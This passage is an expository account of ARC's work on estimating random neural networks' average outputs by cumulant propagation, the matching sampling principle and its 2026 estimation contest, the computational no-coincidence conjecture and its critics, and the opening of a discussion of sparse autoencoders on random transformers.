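If a random network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, we can calculate its average output over Gaussian inputs exactly. Let every input entry be an independent standard Gaussian number. Call the list of weights entering hidden unit i wᵢ, and call the weight from that unit to the output vᵢ. The unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is itself Gaussian. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is |wᵢ|, the length of the list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The ReLU of such a number averages |wᵢ|/√(2π), so the network's average output is

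Σ vᵢ|wᵢ| / √(2π).

In the small network from the first section, |w₁| = √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 and |w₂| is about 0.854. The first unit contributes 1.1 × 1.3/2.507, or about 0.57, and the second contributes about −0.24, so the average output is 0.33, which we found without running the network on any inputs. Only the length of each list of weights matters in the formula, so changing the first unit's weights from (0.5, −1.2) to (1.3, 0) would alter most individual outputs but leave the average at 0.33.

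Across all random networks with one hidden layer, the average output is 0, by the same symmetry of signs as before. If every weight has variance 2/n, then |wᵢ|² averages 2, and the variance of the average output between networks is n × (2/n) × 2/(2π) = 2/π, giving a standard deviation of about 0.8. These figures describe random networks in general, so we need this particular network's weights to find its average output.

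We may not need to know much about the lengths |wᵢ|. With 256 hidden units, they typically differ from √2 by only about 4 per cent, so the average output is close to the sum of the output weights divided by √π. For example, a network whose output weights add up to 1.6 has an average output of about 0.9. This approximation is typically off by 0.035, and sampling would need about 1,100 runs of the network to be as accurate. The exact formula takes about as much arithmetic as one run.

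### Following a distribution through the layers

The exact formula fails at the second hidden layer. The pre-activations there are sums of ReLU outputs, so they are only approximately Gaussian, and their means are no longer 0. Wu and colleagues deal with this by passing an approximate description of the whole distribution through the network, one layer at a time. In the simplest version, mean propagation, the steps are:

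1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input entry.
2. Multiply the list of means by the next grid of weights to get the mean of each pre-activation. To get its variance, add up the squares of its incoming weights and multiply by the average variance in the previous layer.
3. Treat each pre-activation as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of its ReLU.
4. Average these variances over the layer, and return to step 2 until you reach the output.

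For a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ReLU has mean

μΦ(μ/σ) + σ exp(−μ²/2σ²)/√(2π),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. A pre-activation with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 gives 0.083, for example, although the ReLU of −1 is 0.

Mean propagation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, but it ignores relationships between units. ARC illustrates this with the logical circuit "(A and B) and (B and C)", where each letter is TRUE half the time. Each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit is TRUE whenever A, B and C are all TRUE. The covariance of the two brackets is 1/16, and adding it corrects the estimate.

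### What cumulants record

Means, variances and covariances are the first two orders of a longer series of statistics called cumulants. Wu and colleagues define them through averages of products:

- E[X] = κ[X];
- E[XY] = κ[X,Y] + κ[X]κ[Y];
- E[XYZ] = κ[X,Y,Z] + κ[X,Y]κ[Z] + κ[X,Z]κ[Y] + κ[Y,Z]κ[X] + κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z].

Here κ[X] is the mean of X, κ[X,Y] is the covariance of X and Y, and κ[X,X] is the variance of X. Each line adds a cumulant to account for what the lower-order cumulants leave out. Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses recorded as 1 or −1, and Z is their product. All three means and all three covariances are zero, so the variables look unrelated up to second order. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant κ[X,Y,Z] is 1.

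All cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In a wide random network this difference is small. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and discards the rest, with a few exceptions. ARC introduced the method in 2022, though others had already used the versions that stop at means and covariances.

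### Through the weights and the activation function

The step through a grid of weights is exact because pre-activations are weighted sums, and a cumulant of weighted sums is the corresponding weighted sum of cumulants. In the small network, the two pre-activations have variances 1.69 and 0.73, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.04.

The activation function is harder to handle. Wu and colleagues use Hermite polynomials, as in the calculation of correlations between a network's outputs on two inputs, but they centre and scale the polynomials to fit each unit's own mean and standard deviation. If two pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, the covariance of the values after the activation function is

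b₁b₁′c + (1/2!)b₂b₂′c² + (1/3!)b₃b₃′c³ + …

The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on depend on the activation function and the distribution of the first unit's pre-activation, and b₁′, b₂′ and so on are the same quantities for the second unit. The number b₁ is the function's average slope over the first unit's pre-activation, which is ½ for a ReLU whose pre-activation has mean 0. For two such units, whose pre-activations have standard deviations σ and σ′, the series begins c/4 + c²/(4πσσ′).

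For higher orders, Wu and colleagues derive a formula that sums over diagrams. Each diagram shows one way in which cumulants of the pre-activations can link the chosen units. There are infinitely many diagrams, so the algorithm keeps only the largest terms.

### Why repeated units cause trouble

Keeping only the largest terms works well when the two units are different, but badly when the same unit appears twice, as in a variance. The table compares the two cases for the small network.

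| Terms kept | Covariance of the two units | Variance of the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| c only | 0.0100 | 0.42 |
| up to c² | 0.0101 | 0.56 |
| up to c⁴ | 0.0101 | 0.57 |
| all | 0.0101 | 0.58 |

The covariance c of two different pre-activations is usually small, so its powers shrink quickly. At width 256 their correlation is typically about 1/16, which makes the c² term about 2 per cent of the c term. For a unit's variance, c is the variance of its own pre-activation, and the c² term is 32 per cent of the c term at any width. Stopping after the c term therefore omits 27 per cent of every unit's variance. This error is the same for every unit, so it doesn't cancel when the next layer adds the units together.

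Wu and colleagues solve the problem with power cumulants, in which the square or a higher power of a unit's value is a separate variable. To find a variance, for example, they apply the Hermite expansion to the square of the activation function. The expansion's constant term is the mean of that square, and it is exact if the pre-activation is Gaussian. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the exact variance. The covariances between different units still come from the short series.

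They also track one extra number when K is odd. For K = 1, it is the total variance in the layer, which mean propagation uses in step 2. The variance of the next pre-activation includes each unit's variance multiplied by a squared weight, and these terms add up because squared weights are positive. It also includes the covariance of each pair of different units multiplied by a product of two random weights. That product is as likely to be negative as positive, so the covariance terms mostly cancel. For K = 3, the extra number is the sum of the fourth-order cumulants κ[Xᵢ,Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xⱼ] over all i and j.

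A further change, called factorisation, saves computation without altering the estimate. A layer of width 256 has 256³ third-order cumulants, nearly 17 million counting repeats, but far fewer numbers are enough to rebuild them all. For K of 3 or more, the factorised algorithm stores about n^(K−1) numbers instead of nᴷ and runs about n times faster. The constant factor in its running time grows with the square of the depth, so the factorised version is slower for a deep enough network of fixed width.

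### What the theorems guarantee

Random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to estimate the average output with a mean squared error of about ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε² for a fixed depth. Wu and colleagues prove two theorems comparing cumulant propagation with random sampling. In both, the error is averaged over random draws of the weights, so the theorems don't guarantee it for every network.

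- The basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The required error must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised algorithm needs time of order only n/ε², so it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

The basic algorithm matches sampling rather than beating it because K has to be a whole number. Order K gives an error of about 1/nᴷ and takes about n^(K+1) operations per layer. With K = 2, the error is about 1/n² for n³ operations, whereas sampling would need n⁴. But an error slightly smaller than 1/n² requires K = 3, which takes n⁴ operations, the same as sampling. Factorisation reduces this to n³, but it applies only from K = 3 upwards, so the faster result requires a small ε.

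Both theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to cover ReLU, but for now the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

### How well it works at width 256

The experiments used random ReLU networks with widths of 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to get a reference value for its average output. They then compared cumulant propagation with sampling, giving both methods the same number of arithmetic operations, and repeated each comparison with five sets of random weights.

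At width 256, with two hidden layers, the factorised versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers they did between 10 and 100 times better, and with eight they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly, did at most about ten times better than ordinary sampling. GELU networks, and tanh networks with biases, gave similar results to ReLU networks.

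These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, acknowledges that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm without power cumulants or the extra number for odd K. The full algorithm's error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the network was wide enough. Without them, the error stopped shrinking with width and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. This is good evidence that the method works because of how it handles repeated units, as the theory predicts.

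The method has a larger advantage on rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 if its pre-activation is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Third-order propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If an event's probability is 100 times lower than 1/5,695, about 99 in 100 sets of 5,695 samples will not contain it and will give an estimate of 0. Cumulant propagation estimated such probabilities with a relative error below 30 per cent. It remained more accurate than the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

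This is a demanding test of the description the algorithm passes between layers. If a pre-activation is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, it exceeds 3 about three times in ten million. Raising the standard deviation to 0.55 makes that nearly ten times as likely, so even a modest error in the variance would make the estimate badly wrong.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle, mentioned earlier, is a conjecture about any architecture, with any weights, including trained ones. It holds that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation string, such that for any ε the estimator meets three conditions:

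- it takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the outputs, which is what 1/ε² samples achieve on average;
- it is mechanistic.

The explanation string can be at most about as long as the list of weights. As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, because the string could just contain the average output. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context and the rest. The estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen context, and the same string has to work for every context. With enough contexts, the string is too short to list every answer.

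ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses the word to mean that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. As in the earlier example of counting prime factors, the estimator may run the network on some inputs, but may use the results only for those inputs. As a rough test, ARC suggests checking whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Cumulant propagation passes because it uses only the weights and the input distribution.

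The first problem that ARC solved to this standard was about half-spaces. Given k random vectors, how likely is a random direction to lie within 90 degrees of all of them? Equivalently, how often is a single layer of k random ReLU units entirely off? Averaged over all choices of the vectors, the answer is 2⁻ᵏ, but for any particular vectors it depends on the angles between them. For example, for two vectors whose correlation is 1/16, it is about 0.26, compared with the average of 0.25.

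ARC's algorithm takes the vectors one at a time. After each one, it finds the low-degree polynomial that best approximates whether a direction meets all the conditions so far, and at the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. Fitting these polynomials by standard regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, so ARC writes them in terms of Hermite polynomials, which brings the time close to 1/ε². ARC has since extended the approach to random logical formulas and the permanent of a random matrix, but not to half-spaces that a learning algorithm has chosen.

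Neither the half-space algorithm nor cumulant propagation uses an explanation string. In ARC's formal statement, a random network's weights can serve as the context, which leaves no fixed weights for a string to describe. ARC also has a version of the principle in which someone must produce the string in no more time than it took to train the network. Drawing random weights takes almost no time, so there would be too little time to look for structure.

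Even with an empty string, cumulant propagation assumes that all the cumulants it discards are small. This is safe because almost every draw of independent Gaussian weights makes them small. Someone who chose the weights deliberately could make a discarded cumulant large, and the algorithm could not detect this. Training can also make discarded cumulants large, so ARC expects trained networks to need a string that identifies which cumulants matter.

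### Deep, narrow and recurrent networks

The theorems do not cover networks whose depth grows along with their width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the outputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8, which makes the bound 512 times larger when K = 3. Their measurements at width 256 roughly fit the conjecture. Sampling, however, needs the same number of samples for a given relative error at any depth.

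In May 2026 ARC opened this problem to outsiders through a contest with the machine-learning competition host AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. The rules allow sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would not use it.

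The early results do not support that prediction for deep networks. The first phase, from June 2026, used networks of width 256 and depth 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. L/n is then 1/64, as in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues beat sampling.

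*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled from contestants' own reports with a language model's help, suggests what went wrong. The gain from third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. One contestant found that later layers neither shrink nor enlarge an error in the estimated means, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. Many of the highest-scoring entrants published nothing, so the census may have missed better methods.

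Some contestants combined propagation with sampling. One used propagation to calculate the average values at layer 6, then used them to correct a sampled estimate of the final output. This reduced the error by a factor of about 2.4. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that takes 75 per cent of its estimate from a form of covariance propagation and 25 per cent from sampling, and does better than either alone.

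These results show that ARC's existing method is not good enough for deep networks, as ARC said when it announced the contest. They do not refute the matching sampling principle, because it concerns the best possible estimator, not the ones contestants found in a few weeks.

Narrow networks are also difficult because a higher K can make cumulant propagation less accurate on them, whereas more samples always make a sampled average more accurate. Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling when the width stays fixed and the allowed error keeps shrinking.

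Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, may be harder still. Each layer of a random MLP has new weights that are independent of everything before them, but from the second step on, a recurrent network's weights act on values that those same weights produced, so small effects can reinforce each other over many steps. With suitable weights, a recurrent network can carry out any computation. ARC thinks interesting structure can arise in random recurrent networks in ways that would be far less likely in random MLPs. It also thinks a method for estimating the average output of random recurrent networks might be a large step towards the full principle.

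ARC discusses a harder case, in which the estimator has to estimate the average output of a random program without any explanation string. Most random programs have no interesting structure, but a few do, and the estimates must eventually become accurate for those too. The estimator would probably have to search for that structure itself.

### An explanation or a faster calculation?

ARC argues that cumulant propagation is an explanation because a mechanistic estimate involves finding the reason for the average output, whereas sampling only shows that some reason exists. Jacob Hilton, one of the paper's authors, goes further in *Low probability estimation*, presenting the matching sampling principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

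The network with one hidden layer supports this view. From its formula, we can read how much each hidden unit contributes and which changes to the weights would leave the average unchanged. We could not read either directly from a thousand sampled outputs with an average of 0.9.

A person can understand much less of the explanation when the network has more layers. At width 256, covariance propagation tracks 256 means and 32,896 variances and covariances in every layer, and third-order propagation tracks far more. ARC accepts this because it intends its explanations to be used by algorithms. The main test of an explanation is then how accurate an estimate it allows for a given amount of computation.

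But accuracy alone does not make an estimate an explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes a contestant who multiplied the estimates from covariance propagation by 0.992. This reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about three, matching third-order propagation with one five-hundredth of the computation. Nobody has derived 0.992 from the theory, so the correction improves the estimates without explaining why it works. ARC seems to agree that this matters. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it offers a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding, and expresses less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code.

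Cumulant propagation best fits derivation, one of the three senses of "explain" from the first section. It derives an approximate average from the weights, which is more than we get by running the network on one input after another. It doesn't describe the network in fewer bits, because it needs the full list of weights.

The derivation also doesn't make the average any less surprising. The 256-unit network's average output of 0.9 is about 1.1 standard deviations from 0. An average at least that far from 0 has a probability of about one in four, or 2 bits of surprise. The derivation traces this average to the output weights, which add up to 1.6. But that sum is also about 1.1 standard deviations from 0, so it is equally surprising, and nothing about the network explains why its output weights add up to 1.6.

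## If a random network did something very improbable, would there be a reason?

Chance is enough to explain an average output that carries 2 bits of surprise. If a random network did something that carried a million bits of surprise, most people would suspect that its weights had some pattern or that somebody had tampered with them. ARC has tried to turn this suspicion into an exact conjecture, starting from an idea about ordinary mathematics.

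### The digits of π

Mathematicians believe that π is normal, which means roughly that every digit appears equally often in the long run, but nobody has proved it. Gowers asked what justifies such beliefs. His answer was the no-coincidence principle, which says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman discusses this principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

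Suppose that 11 per cent of π's digits were 3s. The first million digits would contain about 110,000 of them instead of 100,000, whereas chance typically produces a difference of only 300. Nobody has seen any sign of a reason for such an excess, and it is hard to think of one that would leave no trace in the first million digits. Gowers therefore infers that π is probably normal.

The principle implies that an improbable pattern has a reason, but not that the pattern will continue. If 11 per cent of the first million digits were 3s, someone relying on past experience would expect the same in the next million, but the reason might apply only to the early digits.

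The reason need not be a proof. Of the odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. The first group tends to stay ahead as larger primes are counted, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. Roughly speaking, the count that splits evenly between the two remainders includes the squares of primes as well as the primes. Every odd square leaves a remainder of 1, so more of the primes must leave a remainder of 3 to keep the split even. Mathematicians find this explanation convincing, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about how primes are distributed.

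Hilton points out that a coincidence is outrageous only if it is still improbable after we account for all the other coincidences that could have happened. A researcher who takes many measurements and reports the oddest one has to account for this too.

### ARC's conjecture about circuits

ARC chose reversible circuits as a setting in which "coincidence" and "reason" could have exact meanings. A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits and never gives two inputs the same output, so it only shuffles the possible strings of bits. ARC's circuits work on strings of 3n bits. The coincidence, which ARC calls P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

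When n is 2, the strings have six bits and 16 of the inputs end in 00. If the circuit shuffled the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a one in four chance of an output ending in 00. The chance that none of them did would be about (3/4)¹⁶, or 1 per cent. In general, N = 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of an output that does too. Treating these chances as independent, the probability of P is about

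(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^N ≈ e^(−N/2ⁿ) = e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is already about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The estimate assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Computer scientists conjecture that no practical test could distinguish sufficiently deep circuits from random shuffles.

ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier, a program that reads a circuit and an explanation string and accepts or rejects them, such that:

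- for every circuit with P, the verifier accepts some explanation string;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, it accepts no string at all.

The verifier's running time and the string's length may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), so the verifier usually doesn't have time to try all 2²ⁿ inputs. The 99 per cent condition rules out a verifier that accepts everything.

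### Why luck is not enough

Random circuits have P far more often than the estimate for random shuffles suggests, because the estimate leaves out circuits such as one that flips every bit. That circuit has P because n zeros at the end of the input become n ones. ARC describes a random circuit as n² layers of n gates, with each gate drawn from the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. When n is 30, the circuit has 27,000 gates. The chance that all the gates in one particular layer flip their bits while the other gates do nothing is 40,320^(−27,000), or about 2^(−413,000). This is far larger than the estimate of e^(−2³⁰), which is about 2^(−1.5 billion).

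The same figures suggest that large circuits don't get P by luck. Specifying the gates and wires for n = 30 takes fewer than 830,000 bits, so there are fewer than 2^(830,000) such circuits. If each had a chance of 2^(−1.5 billion), we would not expect even one to have P. When n increases by 1, the surprise of P doubles, while the number of bits needed to specify a circuit grows only a little faster than n³. The growing number of circuits therefore doesn't support some critics' reply that one will eventually get lucky.

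For a given n, a much larger circuit could show the improbable behaviour by chance, because there are more circuits of its size. It would need 2ⁿ gates, give or take a modest factor. A verifier is allowed more time for a larger circuit, and for one this large it would have time to check every relevant input, so it would not need a reason for the behaviour.

This argument treats every circuit without visible structure as a random shuffle, which is the assumption a sceptic would question. Experiments on small reversible circuits provide some direct evidence. Neyman reports that when ARC drew circuits at random from those with P, the structure responsible was obvious on inspection. He says this leaves open whether the same is true of large circuits.

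### Earlier versions that failed

ARC first considered circuits with n inputs and one output, and the coincidence it chose was a circuit that always outputs 1. A random function would be extremely unlikely to do this, but ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. In some natural designs, such as deep layered circuits, most random circuits give the same output for every input. Deep random ReLU networks often do the same.

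This version also had a trivial solution. A verifier could run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if it got 1 every time. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, and it would wrongly accept a typical random function only about once in a million attempts. It would need no explanation string, so the conjecture would be true whether or not there was a reason for the circuit's behaviour.

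ARC then tried circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, where the coincidence is that no input gives all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a random function gives all zeros on only one input in 2ⁿ, so finding such an input could take impractically many runs. But random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits fix this, because they never map two inputs to the same output and so can't give a constant output.

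ARC is prepared to change the conjecture again if someone finds a clever way to satisfy it by sampling. Even the choice of gates can make the conjecture trivial. If we built circuits only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, a string of all zeros would pass through unchanged. No circuit could then have P, so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

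### When a reason explains only part of a coincidence

Suppose a reversible circuit passes on its first n bits unchanged, without letting them affect anything else, and shuffles the other 2n bits at random. Only 2ⁿ different cases now matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking P. The expected number of failures is 1, so the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. When n is 30, pointing out that the first n bits don't affect the others reduces the surprise of P from about 1.5 billion bits to 1.4 bits.

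Among circuits that ignore n bits, there may be no further reason why one has P and another doesn't. Since the verifier must accept every circuit that has P, it should accept all of these, including the 63 per cent without P. These mistakes don't matter much, because almost no random circuit ignores n bits. The verifier therefore checks whether a circuit has enough structure to make P plausible, which is weaker than proving that P holds.

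A circuit can also have P for a weaker reason. If it ignores only 20 bits when n is 30, its chance of having P is about e^(−1,024), which leaves 1,477 bits of surprise. Specifying such a circuit takes hundreds of thousands of bits, so there are enough of these circuits that we should expect many to have P. Their structure explains nearly all of the original 1.5 billion bits of surprise, and the remaining 1,477 are luck. The conjecture allows for this kind of luck, provided that the verifier can recognise the structure that made P likely enough to occur by luck.

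### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture for random neural networks because such networks are closer than reversible circuits to the systems that people want to explain. Their network has n inputs, n outputs, a width of n and a depth proportional to the logarithm of n. It uses tanh units, which meet the zero-mean condition for nearly independent outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries of 1 or −1 gives an output whose entries are all negative. As before, a verifier must accept some explanation string for every network with this property, but none for 99 per cent of random networks. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

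This coincidence is not improbable enough. For any one input, the n output entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the chance that all are negative is 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is 1. If the outputs on different inputs were independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have no all-negative output. The true share could be higher, because similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so the all-negative outputs would cluster.

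The verifier would then have to accept far more than 1 per cent of random networks, so the conjecture almost certainly fails as written, for a reason unrelated to explanation. Hilton has said that ARC would be equally happy to apply the 99 per cent requirement to random circuits without P, since P is so rare that the change makes no practical difference. Here the change would answer this objection, but the behaviour would still be too common to need a reason. It might be better to require that no input makes the first n/2 output entries all negative. The expected number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2), and the chance of there being none, again treating the outputs as independent, would be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

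How surprising a behaviour must be before it needs a reason depends on whether we are discussing one network or all possible ones. A 256-wide ReLU network like those discussed earlier takes about 3.5 million bits to specify, so among all such networks, some should do things that carry a million bits of surprise purely by luck. But if we initialise one network and it does something we named in advance that carries even 100 bits, luck is not a believable explanation. Either the weights have some structure or somebody selected the network, provided that the estimate of surprise takes the architecture into account.

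### How the conjecture relates to NP and coNP

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. The question of whether a circuit has P is in coNP, because a single input that ends in n zeros and whose output also does proves that the circuit doesn't have P.

Deciding whether a circuit has P is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. Given any circuit C with n inputs and one output, we can build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z when C(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when C(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when C never outputs 1. A short certificate for P would also certify that C never outputs 1, and every question in coNP can be expressed as whether some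 circuit never outputs 1.

If the 99 per cent in ARC's conjecture were 100 per cent, the verifier could never be wrong, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists and the ARC researchers think that NP and coNP are different. The missing 1 per cent lets the verifier accept odd-looking circuits without deciding whether they have P. For example, the circuits in the construction above leave 2n bits unchanged, which random circuits almost never do, so the verifier can accept them all.

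In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona tried to find out how much the 1 per cent matters. A circuit is a false alarm if the verifier accepts it although it lacks P. The string that the verifier accepted and an input that violates P together form a short proof that the circuit is a false alarm. P is general enough that a fast program can translate any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm.

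De Bona's stricter verifier accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and f(C), with a suitable string for each. If C has P, it isn't a false alarm, so f(C) has P too and C still passes. But a false alarm passes only if f(C) is also a false alarm. If each round removes at least a fixed share of the false alarms, repeating the process can make them as rare as we like.

De Bona had to assume that each round removes such a share. Hilton replied that he saw no reason to believe this. He still found the stronger conjecture plausible, and said it would not much reduce his confidence in the principle. The stronger conjecture does not amount to NP = coNP either, because the limits on running time and string length may grow exponentially as the permitted share of false alarms shrinks.

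### Could anyone prove or refute it?

De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but points out that this would be very hard to prove. If NP were equal to coNP, a verifier that never made mistakes would exist and the conjecture would be true. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP are different. That would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. (Here P is the class of questions a program can answer quickly, not ARC's property.)

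A reader of ARC's post suggested another obstacle to refuting the conjecture. Refuting it with an explicit family of circuits would require a proof that they all have P, and that finite proof could serve, with small changes, as the explanation string for every circuit in the family. Neyman answered that this rules out only refutations that present particular circuits. Someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to say which one.

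The conjecture may be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to rule out that some circuit has P by luck. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work and accept it without proof, as everyone accepts that π is normal.

### The case for flukes

In *refuting NCP*, Alek Westover informally tried to find a counterexample. One candidate was random logical formulas with many clauses. Almost all of them are unsatisfiable (no assignment of TRUE and FALSE makes the formula true), and the known kinds of proof that they are unsatisfiable are usually exponentially long. Westover later decided that such examples "don't count". A simple estimate shows why they aren't outrageous. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses of three terms each, a given assignment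 satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This is a good reason to expect no solution, even if every proof is very long.

Westover still expects the principle to fail in general. He thinks it holds for many systems that are roughly "compressible", but for uninteresting reasons. Before ARC turned to circuits, it had considered a similar case, a version of the principle for counting triangles in random graphs. That version turned out to be true, but the setting was too simple for the result to be informative.

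Other critics argue that most mathematical facts are arbitrary. If we pick a complicated program and run it for 15,000 steps, there may be no explanation of why it hasn't stopped except that we ran it and it didn't. This is a good objection to the claim that every fact has a reason, but the no-coincidence principle is only about facts that seem very improbable. Many programs run for a long time, so it isn't surprising when one does. To refute the principle, critics would need a true fact that looked almost impossible given all the structure anyone could point out. They could never be sure they had one, since there might be a reason that nobody had noticed.

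In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi calls the no-coincidence principle the "cornerstone" of ARC's research. When he and his colleagues looked at famous theorems and conjectures, they could nearly always find an informal reason not much more complicated than the statement. For instance, treating the primes as random numbers that gradually thin out gives a short argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, though a proof would probably be extremely long. Matolcsi still finds the principle dubious. Famous statements are also a biased sample, since mathematicians tend to study questions that seem to have interesting answers.

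Matolcsi also worries that, even if every outrageous coincidence has a reason, it may be very hard to write a verifier that can recognise all of these reasons. Mathematicians have used informal arguments for centuries, but nobody has created a formal language for them like the one that exists for proofs.

### What would follow if the conjecture were false

ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and might lead it to change its research direction. It would first want to check that the conjecture hadn't failed because of flawed wording. Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models.

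That conclusion is stronger than the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, every verifier that meets the 99 per cent condition misses some circuits with P, but those circuits could be extremely rare and nothing like those produced by training. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation string exists, and people might be unable to find it. For example, someone can deliberately build a network that hides its structure from others, even though the builder could explain it.

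A true fluke would also be less of a problem for ARC's later matching sampling principle than for the no-coincidence conjecture. Under the conjecture, an explanation string can't just be a claim that the circuit has P by luck, because anyone could write the same string for any circuit and the verifier has no quick way to check it. Under the matching sampling principle, the estimator can use the string without checking it, so the string could simply record the fluke, as ARC allows for networks selected for being unlucky.

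## Why do interpretability tools find meaningful features in random networks?

Unlike ARC, most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can read, so they have built tools that search a network for parts with a recognisable meaning. Several of the best-known tools find many such parts even in random networks, which we might not expect if nearly all the detail in those networks is accidental.

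### Sparse autoencoders and automated scoring

At each layer, a language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers and using only a few concepts at a time. They call this superposition. To try to recover the concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network with one very wide hidden layer whose units are called features. The SAE learns to reproduce the activations while keeping almost all of its features off. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, an SAE might have 262,144 features, of which only 32 can be on at once.

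There are too many features to study by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages that strongly activate a feature and write a short description of what they have in common. In a test called fuzzing, a language model then gets the description and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

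### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was at "step 0", before any training;
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaced every grid of weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that grid;
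- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) and the trained output weights left in place;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but received fresh noise instead of an embedding each time a token appeared.

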